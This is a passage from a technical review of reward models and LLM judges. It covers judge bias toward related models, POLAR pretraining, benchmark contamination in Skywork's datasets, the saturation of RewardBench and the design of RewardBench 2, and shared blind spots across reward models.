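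Style is a large part of what the judges respond to. Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of surface feature at a time while keeping the content, then repeated the judging with the newer Gemini 2.0. For GPT-4o and Gemini, neutralizing style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing format cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change cut it less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Changing only the wording lowered the score less than changing style or format did. A good part of the effect remains after rewriting, and the experiment doesn't identify what causes it.

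Judges apparently favour their students' answers without recognizing them. When asked to pick out their own student's answers, they did no better than chance, although a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. This differs from ordinary self-preference, where a judge favours its own answers. Li and colleagues cite 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues suggesting that judges prefer those answers because they recognize them. Their own comparison of the two biases is very small. On AlpacaEval, with a GPT-4 model as the judge, that model ranks one place higher than in human voting. Three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues count as its students, rank 1.33 places higher on average.

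Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as math problems, and stronger on programming and writing, where developers still depend on reward models.

Human labels allow a more direct test of the objection that the favoured model is just better. Li and colleagues collected human-judged comparisons in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They counted how often the judge picked the related model's answer when people preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it did the reverse. An unbiased judge would err equally in both directions and score zero. The result was 17.8 points in favour of the related model. Some of this gap may reflect a preference for length or polish rather than for related models, but quality as people judged it can't explain the gap.

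Changing the judge's instructions left the gap at 18.3 points, and paraphrasing the answers left it at 18.7, which seems at odds with the rewriting experiment. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced it to 15.6. Only calibrating the judge against a separate set of examples made a large difference, reducing the gap to 7.3.

### Learning to recognize who wrote an answer

If style leaks into reward models anyway, training one to tell language models apart sounds like asking for trouble. That is roughly what *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* proposed in July 2025. The method, POLAR, comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, and it needs no preference labels for its pretraining stage. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that produces the answers.)

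Each training example starts with a piece of ordinary text, cut off at a random point. One language model writes two continuations and a different one writes a third. POLAR reads two continuations at a time, and the Bradley–Terry loss trains it to score a pair by the same author above a pair by different authors:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, A_1, A_2) - r(p, A_1, B_1)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the opening text, $A_1$ and $A_2$ come from one model, $B_1$ comes from another, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The researchers used 184 models, of which 106 were released models from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, and 78 were successive checkpoints of a single InternLM model. The larger version of POLAR, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of text from these models.

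A second stage uses human rankings of three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer serves as a reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst when it compares both with that reference. In use, someone supplies a reference answer, and the score reflects how well a new answer matches it.

On preference tests, POLAR-7B beat the version of WorldPM-72B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback by 5.8 points on average, with about a tenth of the parameters. But the main test gave POLAR the top-ranked answer to each question as a reference to help it judge which of the next two was better. The researchers also tried giving the conventional reward models this reference, and reported the higher of their scores with and without it. Those models had not been trained to use a reference, and two whose results the paper gives in detail did slightly worse with it.

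The 5.8 points also don't show that the pretraining works. A version that skipped it and had only the fine-tuning with references was competitive on the same tests. The benefit of pretraining shows up when the reward model trains a language model. The table gives InternLM3-8B's average over 20 benchmarks after reinforcement learning with different reward models:

| Reward model | Average |
|---|---|
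| None (starting point) | 56.5 |
| 7B, without policy pretraining or references | 59.7 |
| WorldPM-72B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 60.5 |
| 7B, with references but no policy pretraining | 60.8 |
| POLAR-7B | 63.2 |

References added about 1 point, and pretraining added another 2.4. Fine-tuning InternLM3 on the reference answers gave no improvement (56.4), so POLAR does more than train the language model to copy them.

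Recognizing which model wrote a text must largely mean recognizing its style. Two continuations of the same text by the same model can differ in every fact but share vocabulary, rhythm and a tendency to repeat themselves. The researchers even preserved signs of this repetition when they trimmed repetitive text. However, 78 of the models that wrote the text are the same model at different stages of training, and these probably differ more in competence than in style. About 99% of the text also comes from models without chat training, so POLAR has seen relatively little of the polished tone that people associate with one company's assistant.

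POLAR also has no fixed bias towards one model's style. A conventional reward model that favours GPT-4o's style will do so on every prompt, whereas POLAR should favour whatever resembles the reference. This moves the source of bias from the weights to the choice of references. The researchers took their references for reinforcement learning from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models, so any bias towards those models' styles would enter there.

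The human rankings could have taught POLAR to judge answers by something other than which model wrote them, if all three answers to a prompt came from the same model. According to the paper's description of the method, they did. But according to its appendix, the researchers took two existing answers for most prompts and added a third from one of the same four models. If people usually ranked the added answer first, POLAR would have had those models' answers as its references in fine-tuning too.

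Two worked examples in the paper give some idea of how much style affects the score. One asks for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. An answer that copies the reference almost word for word but replaces the spice and sandworms with magic and wizards scores −7.7. An accurate joke in completely different words scores −6.9, so content counted slightly more than style in this example.

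The other example is a question about how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry", with a plain one-sentence reference answer. Repeating the reference scores 0.7, a correct answer that spells out the word first scores −6.5, and the reference's sentence with the wrong number scores −9.5. POLAR ranks the three correctly, but the differently worded correct answer scores 7.2 points below the reference and only 3.0 above the wrong answer. In reinforcement learning, this gap would keep pushing a language model toward the reference's phrasing even after it had stopped miscounting.

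## Whether the benchmark gains are real

Nearly all the evidence for preference checkpoints comes from benchmark scores, and a score can rise without the reward model getting better at judging answers. The training data may have contained the test questions, or the developers may have tried many versions and kept the one that did best on that test. Even a real gain may not lead to a better language model.

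### Finding test questions in training data

Developers usually check for strings of consecutive words, called n-grams, that appear in both the training data and the benchmark. They remove any training prompt that shares a long enough string with a test prompt.

Suppose a benchmark includes the prompt "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a message in a bottle." A training prompt that only adds "Please" at the front shares all 15 words, so a search for shared 13-word strings correctly flags it. A search for 7-word strings would also flag "What are the advantages and disadvantages of using solar panels?" and "What are the advantages and disadvantages of using Python for web development?" as a match, because they share their first eight words, even though the questions are unrelated. Searching for longer strings avoids such errors, but a 13-word search misses any test prompt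 shorter than 13 words, even if the training data contains an exact copy.

Matching on consecutive words misses translations, and it misses paraphrases at any practical match length. "Tell me a tale in which the man who looks after a lighthouse discovers a letter inside a bottle" is a prompt for the same story as the original but never shares more than two consecutive words with it.

Having a benchmark prompt in the training data also helps a reward model less than seeing an exam question in advance helps a student. The benchmark tests whether the model can pick the better of several specific answers, and a training pair with the same prompt usually contains different answers.

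### The overlap in Skywork's first dataset

In 2024, RewardBench's developers told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in Skywork's first dataset might overlap with the benchmark. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, which supplied 27,785 of the dataset's roughly 82,000 pairs. Magpie Ultra's makers generated prompts by giving Llama 3.1 405B only the formatting that precedes a user's message and letting the model write the message. RewardBench's developers suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. That training could have been accidental, because some RewardBench prompts trace back to Alpaca, a widely used training dataset. Liu and colleagues say the cause remains unclear.

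They ran the RewardBench team's script, which looks for shared strings of 7 to 13 words, on their own data and on two other popular datasets:

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |

Liu and colleagues produced version 0.2, which has about 77,000 pairs, by deleting the Magpie Ultra pairs that matched RewardBench prompts. This removed over 90% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only a third. About 15% of the benchmark's 2,985 prompts still had a match in the cleaned data. Liu and colleagues think these remaining matches are probably harmless.

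Version 0.1 had about eight matching training prompts for each matched test prompt. These repeats could come from a model that keeps regenerating a memorized prompt, or from a stock phrase that appears in many unrelated questions. We can't tell which from the counts alone.

Liu and colleagues then retrained both of their reward models on version 0.2. The RewardBench scores went up slightly. Their later paper on the second generation also gives both versions' scores on six other tests:

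| Test | Llama 8B, before → after | Gemma 27B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.5 → 93.1 | 93.8 → 94.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 → 71.8 | 75.8 → 75.3 |
| PPE, human votes | 62.1 → 62.2 | 60.3 → 63.6 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 60.3 → 62.5 | 60.1 → 61.9 |
| RMB | 69.2 → 66.6 | 69.5 → 69.4 |
| RM-Bench | 71.8 → 64.7 | 68.5 → 67.6 |
| JudgeBench | 62.0 → 62.9 | 65.2 → 66.5 |

Liu and colleagues point out that contamination should have made the first version score higher. They suggest that many of the deleted pairs had preference labels that conflicted with RewardBench's, which is plausible because ArmoRM had labelled them. Deleting every remaining pair with a matched prompt left the RewardBench results almost unchanged.

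This is good evidence that the overlapping pairs weren't inflating the scores by much, but not that the cleaning improved the models. The gains on RewardBench are about half a point, while scores on the other tests moved in both directions, in one case by seven points. Liu and colleagues also used a validation set to decide when to stop the second round of training, a step they don't mention for the first.

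The large drop on RM-Bench is odd. Losing the benefit of leaked prompts might explain it, but according to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench uses the same pool of prompts as RewardBench, so the score should have dropped on both. The Gemma model lost less than a point on RewardBench.

The retraining also can't rule out contamination in the backbone. If Llama 3.1 8B's own training data included the benchmark's prompts, as RewardBench's team suspects the 405B model's did, both versions of the reward model started with that advantage. Comparing accuracy on the 673 matched prompts with accuracy on the rest would be a more direct test, but Liu and colleagues report only overall scores.

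### Checks on the newer datasets

For Skywork's second dataset, Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared a 13-word string with a prompt from any of their benchmarks. On inspection, about 23% of the flagged samples were false matches. They later searched the prompts and both answers for shared strings of 5 to 13 words and had a large Qwen3 model review the matches, which found no real contamination among the new matches. They allowed no overlap in the human-labelled pairs.

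This is a thorough check of its kind, but the Qwen3 model reviewed only what the word search flagged. It would not have seen a paraphrase that shares no five consecutive words with the original.

RewardBench 2 provides better evidence because it came out in June 2025, after Liu and colleagues had run their main data experiments, so those experiments don't include it. Most of its prompts were new, and Skywork's Llama model still beat the best earlier open reward model in their comparison by more than seven points. Leaked test questions therefore probably don't explain most of that lead.

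Wang and colleagues describe how they built WorldPM's training data and tested the model, but they don't mention checking for overlap between that data and the benchmarks. They call the StackExchange content "entirely out-of-domain" for the benchmarks, but that describes its subject and style, and the same question could still appear in both. PPE and RM-Bench take problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and people post competition problems on StackExchange's mathematics site.

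One of WorldPM's smaller experiments suggests that leaked mathematics problems didn't matter much. It trained separate 7B models on Stack Overflow, on the mathematics site and on the other StackExchange sites. The three scored 63.0%, 62.0% and 62.0% on PPE's checkable answers, and 74.9%, 75.0% and 72.3% on RM-Bench. If leaked mathematics problems were responsible for the scores, the model trained on programming questions should have done worse than the one trained on mathematics. But WorldPM's full training run used far more pairs, which were more likely to include test questions, and a model ten times as large, which had more capacity to memorize them.

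PPE's human votes are less exposed to this problem. Malik and colleagues compared earlier reward model benchmarks, and this was the only general test whose prompts were both human-written and previously unused. Starting from WorldPM added 0.8 to 1.9 points on this test at 72B, depending on the fine-tuning data. The much larger gains on coding and mathematics come from tests built on older public problems. Those gains may still be real, but a search for overlap would make them easier to trust.

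### How a checkpoint could carry contamination

A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded preference checkpoint on 7,000 pairs can search those pairs for test questions and find none, even if the checkpoint saw test questions earlier among millions of other pairs. Every reward model built on that checkpoint would start with whatever advantage it gained from them. If such a model then outscored one built on the plain backbone, part of the gain attributed to preference pretraining would come from leaked questions.

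This explanation is more plausible for small gains than for large ones. If a clean model gets 78% of test items right, memorizing a random 1% of the items raises its score by only 0.22 points. To produce WorldPM's average gain with HelpSteer2 at 72B, from 78.0 to 81.3, the checkpoint would have had to memorize the right choice for about 15% of the items and retain it through fine-tuning. Nothing in the paper suggests overlap on that scale. But memorizing less than 2% of the items would be enough to produce the average gain with the largest fine-tuning set, which was only 0.3 points.

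OffsetBias-RM is a public example of how overlap could spread from one model to another. It started from FsfairX, which was trained on Preference 700K, a dataset with matches for more than a quarter of RewardBench's prompts. A search of OffsetBias-RM's own fine-tuning pairs would miss any test questions that FsfairX had seen. FsfairX may have gained nothing from the matches, as seems to be true of Skywork's models.

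Benchmark contamination could also spread through labels. ArmoRM, which extends FsfairX, labelled most of Skywork's first dataset. If ArmoRM judges RewardBench's questions well partly because FsfairX was trained on them, a new model could learn some of the same judgments from ArmoRM's labels, even if its training data shared no text with the benchmark. This is conjecture, and a search for matching text could not test it.

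Outsiders can inspect a checkpoint's training data only if it is available to them. Liu and colleagues note that the InternLM2 reward models were trained on 2.4 million closed-source pairs. For such models, the practical alternative is to use a test written after their release.

### Why RewardBench stopped being informative

Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench, released in 2024, to include challenging questions. Many open reward models now score above 90%, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues compared 31 of the best and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on newer tests could rise, fall or stay the same.

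Two models built on Gemma 2 27B show how much a high score can hide. Skywork's cleaned-up version gets 94.3 on RewardBench, and Dorka's model, derived from Skywork's, gets 94.4. On RMB they score 69.4 and 53.4, and on JudgeBench 66.5 and 57.5. (Dorka's model is also close to chance on PPE's human votes, so some of the gap could come from how Liu and colleagues ran it.)

Frick and colleagues found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. A negative correlation among a few closely matched models can be a fluke of which ones the researchers picked, but it means that a lead of a point or two at the top of this ranking is no reason to prefer one model over another.

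Saturation doesn't imply contamination, because reward models may simply have become good at these questions. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark whose questions aren't in their data by using its scores to choose between versions. For example, if eight equally good versions each have an independent random error of about 0.4 points, the highest-scoring one will score 0.6 points too high on average.

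Skywork's first paper shows both the risk of overfitting to a benchmark and some restraint. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores, and the best beat the runner-up by 93.8 to 93.7. After release, further data filtering raised the two models' scores to 96.8 and 95.5. They held those versions back for more testing and wrote that they couldn't tell whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

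Malik and colleagues found indirect evidence of overfitting across the field. They trained their own reward models without tuning them to either version of RewardBench, and those models' scores on the two versions agreed closely. Other developers' models showed a weaker relationship, which Malik and colleagues suggest may be because developers tuned them to the original test. But those models also differ more in design and training data, which could weaken the relationship without any tuning.

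They report a correlation of 0.97 across 17 models of their own, but this slightly overstates the agreement because three of the models are deliberately bad, with scores as low as 6% on RewardBench 2. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.90.

### How RewardBench 2 works

About 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts are unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, collected with their consent through a project called WildChat. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against twenty widely used language model benchmarks and found no overlap. They started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after filtering and manual checks:

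| Domain | Items | What the right answer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoid factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obey an added rule, such as avoiding the letter *u* |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reach the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | Refuse or comply as the request warrants |
| Focus | 495 | Answer the question actually asked |
| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer must outscore every wrong one |

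Ties questions, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", have many equally good answers. A reward model loses points if its scores for the correct answers differ more from one another than from its scores for the wrong answers.

Language models helped decide which benchmark answers count as correct. For the factuality questions, GPT-4o labelled answers as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each set of four. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed, but this would not remove errors that both models made. Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics item by hand because even strong language models were unreliable.

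Malik and colleagues also had to keep the benchmark from favouring particular backbones. In a separate experiment, they had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (the Allen Institute's family, itself derived from Llama) each ranked answers from their own lineage somewhat higher than the other reward models did. The pattern held when the researchers separated the reward models by preference data, so the bias comes from the backbone. A benchmark with right answers from only one family would favour reward models built on that family, so RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 different models.

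Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop could come from the format, since the right answer now has to outscore three wrong answers instead of one. A model that scores the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because all three comparisons involve the same right answer. So the drop doesn't show that the old scores were inflated. Changes in the models' ranking would be more informative.

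Skywork's second-generation Llama model leads the ranking that Malik and colleagues published, with a score of 84.1. Two versions of LMUnit, a much larger judge that checks answers against written criteria, follow with 82.1 and 80.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scores 79.5. Precise instruction following is the hardest domain for most of these models. Skywork's model scores 66.3 there, and most of the others score below 50.

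That ranking dates from 2025, and the best LLM judges now score much higher. *JudgeProfile* reports a starting score of 94.4% for Kimi-K3, which suggests that RewardBench 2 may soon become saturated, as the original did.

The benchmark's questions are no longer unseen either. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 of them in its method for developing written instructions for LLM judges. The researchers correctly kept those questions out of their own test, but that left only 60 on precise instruction following and 83 on mathematics. Anyone who later runs a judge with those instructions on the full benchmark will be testing it partly on questions used to develop the instructions.

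### What a higher score buys

Malik and colleagues first tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models do in best-of-N sampling. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. Scores in the Factuality domain were the most predictive.

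That correlation applies to candidates of very mixed quality. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but so many of those models' answers were already correct that the choice of reward model made less difference. They kept the weaker model because it gave a clearer signal.

Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then averaged its scores on nine tasks. The model averaged 54.1 before this training.

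| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu backbone, matching training prompts (9) | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu backbone, Skywork data only (2) | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct backbone (3) | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately poor (3) | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three Llama-based models have the highest RewardBench 2 scores and perform best in best-of-N, but they barely improved the language model in PPO. Within the top row, the reward model that scored 49.8 produced a slightly better language model than the one that scored 68.5. Without the deliberately poor models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result is about −0.7. Malik and colleagues found the same mismatch with RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE.

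The paper's explanation is that a reward model works best when it comes from the same lineage as the language model it trains, and when both have seen similar prompts. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. It appeared even though Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues didn't test a backbone from another family, such as Qwen, because PPO is hard to set up when the reward model and the language model use different tokenizers.

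A mismatch doesn't always do this much damage, since Qwen2.5-7B did well after training with Skywork's Llama reward model. The two results don't conflict directly, because Liu and colleagues used different data and measured chat quality, whereas most of Malik and colleagues' tasks test knowledge and skills. Together, the results suggest that how much a mismatch hurts performance depends on the setup.

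A different kind of benchmark might predict training results better. *Probing Preference Representations* describes MRMBench, which freezes the reward model and trains a small classifier to read six qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, from its internal vector. It reports a strong correlation between MRMBench scores and results after PPO. But the benchmark's data comes from HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF, both also sources of Preference 700K. A model trained on Preference 700K, such as FsfairX, may therefore do well on MRMBench because it has already learned from the same annotators, even if none of the test items were in its training data.

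Malik and colleagues recommend that developers who plan to use reinforcement learning copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading its weights. With an ordinary reward model, that means training a backbone from the language model's own lineage on the same preference pairs. With WorldPM, it would mean repeating the training on 15 million forum pairs, which the public checkpoint was supposed to make unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' own reinforcement learning test doesn't show whether developers need to repeat that training, because the reward model and the language model it trained were both from the Qwen family.

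## Whether reward models from different developers share blind spots

Developers who copy a successful reward model's recipe or download its weights produce a model related to the original. Liu and colleagues at Skywork found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench in 2025 either built, directly or indirectly, on Skywork's own first-generation reward model or had been trained on very similar data. They took the overlap as a sign that open reward models and datasets had stagnated since September 2024.

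Reward models with shared ancestry are more likely to make the same errors, but they don't always. On RMB, for example, Dorka's reward model scores far below the Skywork model it started from, so the two must differ on much of that test. Unrelated models can also make the same mistake if a question is misleading enough, so shared errors don't prove shared ancestry.

### One line of descent

Much of the overlap between developers' reward models comes from a single chain of reused labels and weights. The chain begins with Preference 700K, a public dataset that Liu and colleagues describe in their first Skywork paper. Language models wrote about 90% of its answers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of its labels.

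| Link | What carried over | What could weaken the link |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 → Preference 700K | More than half of the labels | Other labellers supplied the rest |
| Preference 700K → FsfairX | The training pairs | The Llama backbone has leanings of its own |
| FsfairX → ArmoRM | The starting weights | ArmoRM scores several qualities separately and weighs them by context |
| ArmoRM → Skywork's first dataset | 59,539 of 81,973 labels | People and GPT-4 labelled the rest |
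| Skywork's first dataset → SynPref-40M | The seed pairs | People and language models checked the labels again |
| SynPref-40M → Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million curated pairs | Human-verified labels guided the filters |

Skywork's papers document every link except the two through FsfairX, which makes those the less certain part of the chain.

People labelled only 17% of the pairs in the first Skywork dataset, while ArmoRM labelled 73% and GPT-4 labelled 10%. The seed for SynPref-40M was the version of this dataset without the suspected test questions. ArmoRM had labelled all the deleted pairs, so its share of the seed was slightly lower, at about 71%.

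Errors were probably least likely to be inherited through the seed data, because a mistake by ArmoRM had to survive the second check. But labels from models also entered through the second stage of the pipeline. Liu and colleagues put every pair that came with a human label into the first stage, so none of the roughly 39 million pairs in the second stage had one. Those pairs kept their original labels wherever the filters agreed.

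Nobody appears to have traced a single preference from GPT-4 to Skywork-Reward-V2. If each of the six links between them preserved 70% of it, about 12% would remain. A link can also strengthen a preference, though; Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training pairs. The chain is a reason to test for a shared bias, but it doesn't predict how large that bias would be.

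### The monoculture argument

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms can collectively make worse hires when they all screen applicants with the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method. When firms judge independently, one can hire a good applicant whom another has misjudged, which is no longer possible when they share an algorithm. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied how this problem affects applicants. If many employers' systems share components, all of them may reject the same person, which researchers call systemic exclusion.

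In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring with real resumes and 20 language models. Each firm ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Some of those applicants were presumably wrong for the job, and the models agreed about them because that judgment was correct. In an earlier, different reply to the monoculture argument, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two of the paper's authors, argued that applicants can benefit on average, because firms still hire about as many people and applicants with offers have more firms to choose from. That argument depends on a roughly fixed number of jobs, and reward models have no obvious equivalent.

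For reward models, chat assistants are the counterpart of firms. If several assistants learn from reward models that all underrate plain, short answers, someone who needs such answers gains little by switching between them. This harm requires a shared error, but it could occur even if the reward models had no common ancestor.

### Telling shared errors from shared accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often two language models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On a set of four-option questions answered by 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong choices were random. On a set with up to ten options and 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

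Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 75% of all errors and the other two split the rest, two models that err independently will still choose the same wrong option 59% of the time when both are wrong. The models could therefore share a tendency to choose plausible wrong answers without having learned it from each other.

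Shared ancestry has its own effect on how often models agree on wrong answers. On the larger set, sharing an architecture raised this agreement by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. On the four-option set, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5.5. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different developers.

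This measure doesn't work for preference pairs. Each pair has only one wrong choice, so two reward models that are both wrong always agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure that does work, called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. Two reward models that are each right on 90% of pairs would be expected to agree on 82% (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). If they actually agree on 91%, then $\kappa$ is 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of pairs instead of 1%. Two models that are each right on 60% of pairs and also agree on 91% would have a $\kappa$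 of 0.81.

Goel and colleagues extended the measure to multiple-choice questions and to the models' probabilities, then applied it to 130 language models. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the evaluated model's accuracy.

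The later paper *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adds controls for both the average accuracy of a pair of models and the gap between their accuracies. Its 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so treating the pairs as independent would make the results look too certain. The paper therefore resamples whole models when it estimates uncertainty.

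The most relevant later study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), tested LLM judges choosing between two answers. It used ten judges, made by giving five open models two prompts each. The judges' errors on RewardBench 2 had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

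Some of that correlation could come from wrong labels in the benchmark. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges another 4% of the pairs. Every judge will appear 92% accurate, and whenever the label is wrong, the judges that choose correctly will all appear to make the same error. The apparent correlation is 0.46, and shared errors appear 6.5 times as often as expected by chance, although the judges share no blind spots. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they report this check for the ten open judges. Those judges averaged only 63% accuracy, and label errors matter much more when judges make few errors of their own.

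On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the same three judges agreed with the labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Wrong labels would have to be very common to explain that. The judges may share a view of what counts as safe that differs from the annotators', which would be a blind spot only if the annotators are right.

A similar problem affects forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome. But errors can also correlate because the outcomes are unpredictable. If two forecasters give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors match perfectly.

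Hossain and colleagues also tested two explanations for shared errors. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one, so judges from different companies can't be assumed to be independent. Preference training doesn't seem to be the general cause either, since training three of the open models with GRPO lowered the average correlation slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. A smaller fact-checking study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), likewise found that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge had more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes.

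These results are about language models that answer questions or write verdicts. They are a reason to suspect that reward models with a scalar head share errors, but they don't measure those errors.

### Mistakes that reward models make together

In their 2025 study of ten reward models, Christian and colleagues compared how each pair of models ranked every possible one-word answer. Backbone alone explained about 27% of the variance in how similar the rankings were, according to their 2026 paper. When they added developer, model size and position on the RewardBench leaderboard, position accounted for most of the explained variance. In the best-fitting regression model, the coefficient was 0.69 for position and 0.05 for backbone, and the two factors together explained 80% of the variance.

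Christian and colleagues suggest that models close together on the leaderboard are similar because they fit the same external standard about equally well. Shared ancestry could also produce this pattern, because models close together on the leaderboard often had a parent model in common. The models in second, third and fifth place are two Skywork Gemma models and Dorka's derivative of one of them, and those in places 10 to 12 are Skywork's Llama model and two models that start from it. The regression didn't include shared ancestry as a factor.

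The same study compared the models with people. EloEverything is a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices, which gave a ranking of about 7,500 items. Christian and colleagues had the reward models score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Given two random items, two reward models put them in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the human ranking agreed about 65% of the time. (The paper reports these as Kendall correlations of 0.55 and 0.29.)

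So the models resembled each other more than they resembled these users. Some of their departures from the human ranking look like a common blind spot:

| Item | Human rank | Average rank among the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Black people | 202.55 | 6,591 |

Christian and colleagues suggest that the last result comes from harmlessness training, because names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected answers. A reward model could learn from such pairs to penalize the name itself. This would be a worrying error, but the ten models can't show how far it extends because all of them are tied to Skywork's weights or data. The website's users weren't a representative sample either, and they saw pictures.

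The models also differed considerably. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Christian and colleagues stress these differences and warn against treating reward models as interchangeable.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* offers some evidence from complete answers. Three annotators judged each of 50 RewardBench items sampled from those that the study's ten best reward models most often got wrong. Their majority choice matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time, so wrong labels don't explain these errors. The errors could still come from the preference data, which was the same for all the models, or from the difficulty of the questions.

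*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tests 27 reward models for social bias and examines five closely. Three are Skywork's first-generation Llama model, ArmoRM and INF-ORM. The other two, InternLM2 and Eurus, predate Skywork's dataset and have different backbones. The leading models tended to score stereotypes about race and religion below the opposite statement, but scored stereotypes about gender and profession above it. Across 24 models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but not gender stereotypes (−0.37).

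The models shared a preference for gender stereotypes on one test, but they didn't lean in the same direction on another, whose sentences differ only in a pronoun. The first result therefore doesn't imply that they share a general bias.

The same study shows how a test can create an apparent blind spot. When the five models had to pick the more pleasant of two situations, they all scored close to chance, between 42% and 59% on the standard questions. The original prompt hadn't asked for a pleasant situation. When the researchers added that request, all five scored between 69% and 79%.

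### Averaging several reward models

A developer worried about one reward model's errors can average the scores of several, called an ensemble. If every model's error has the variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have the correlation $r$, the average of $k$ models has the error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

More models shrink only the second term. The table gives the remaining variance as a share of a single model's:

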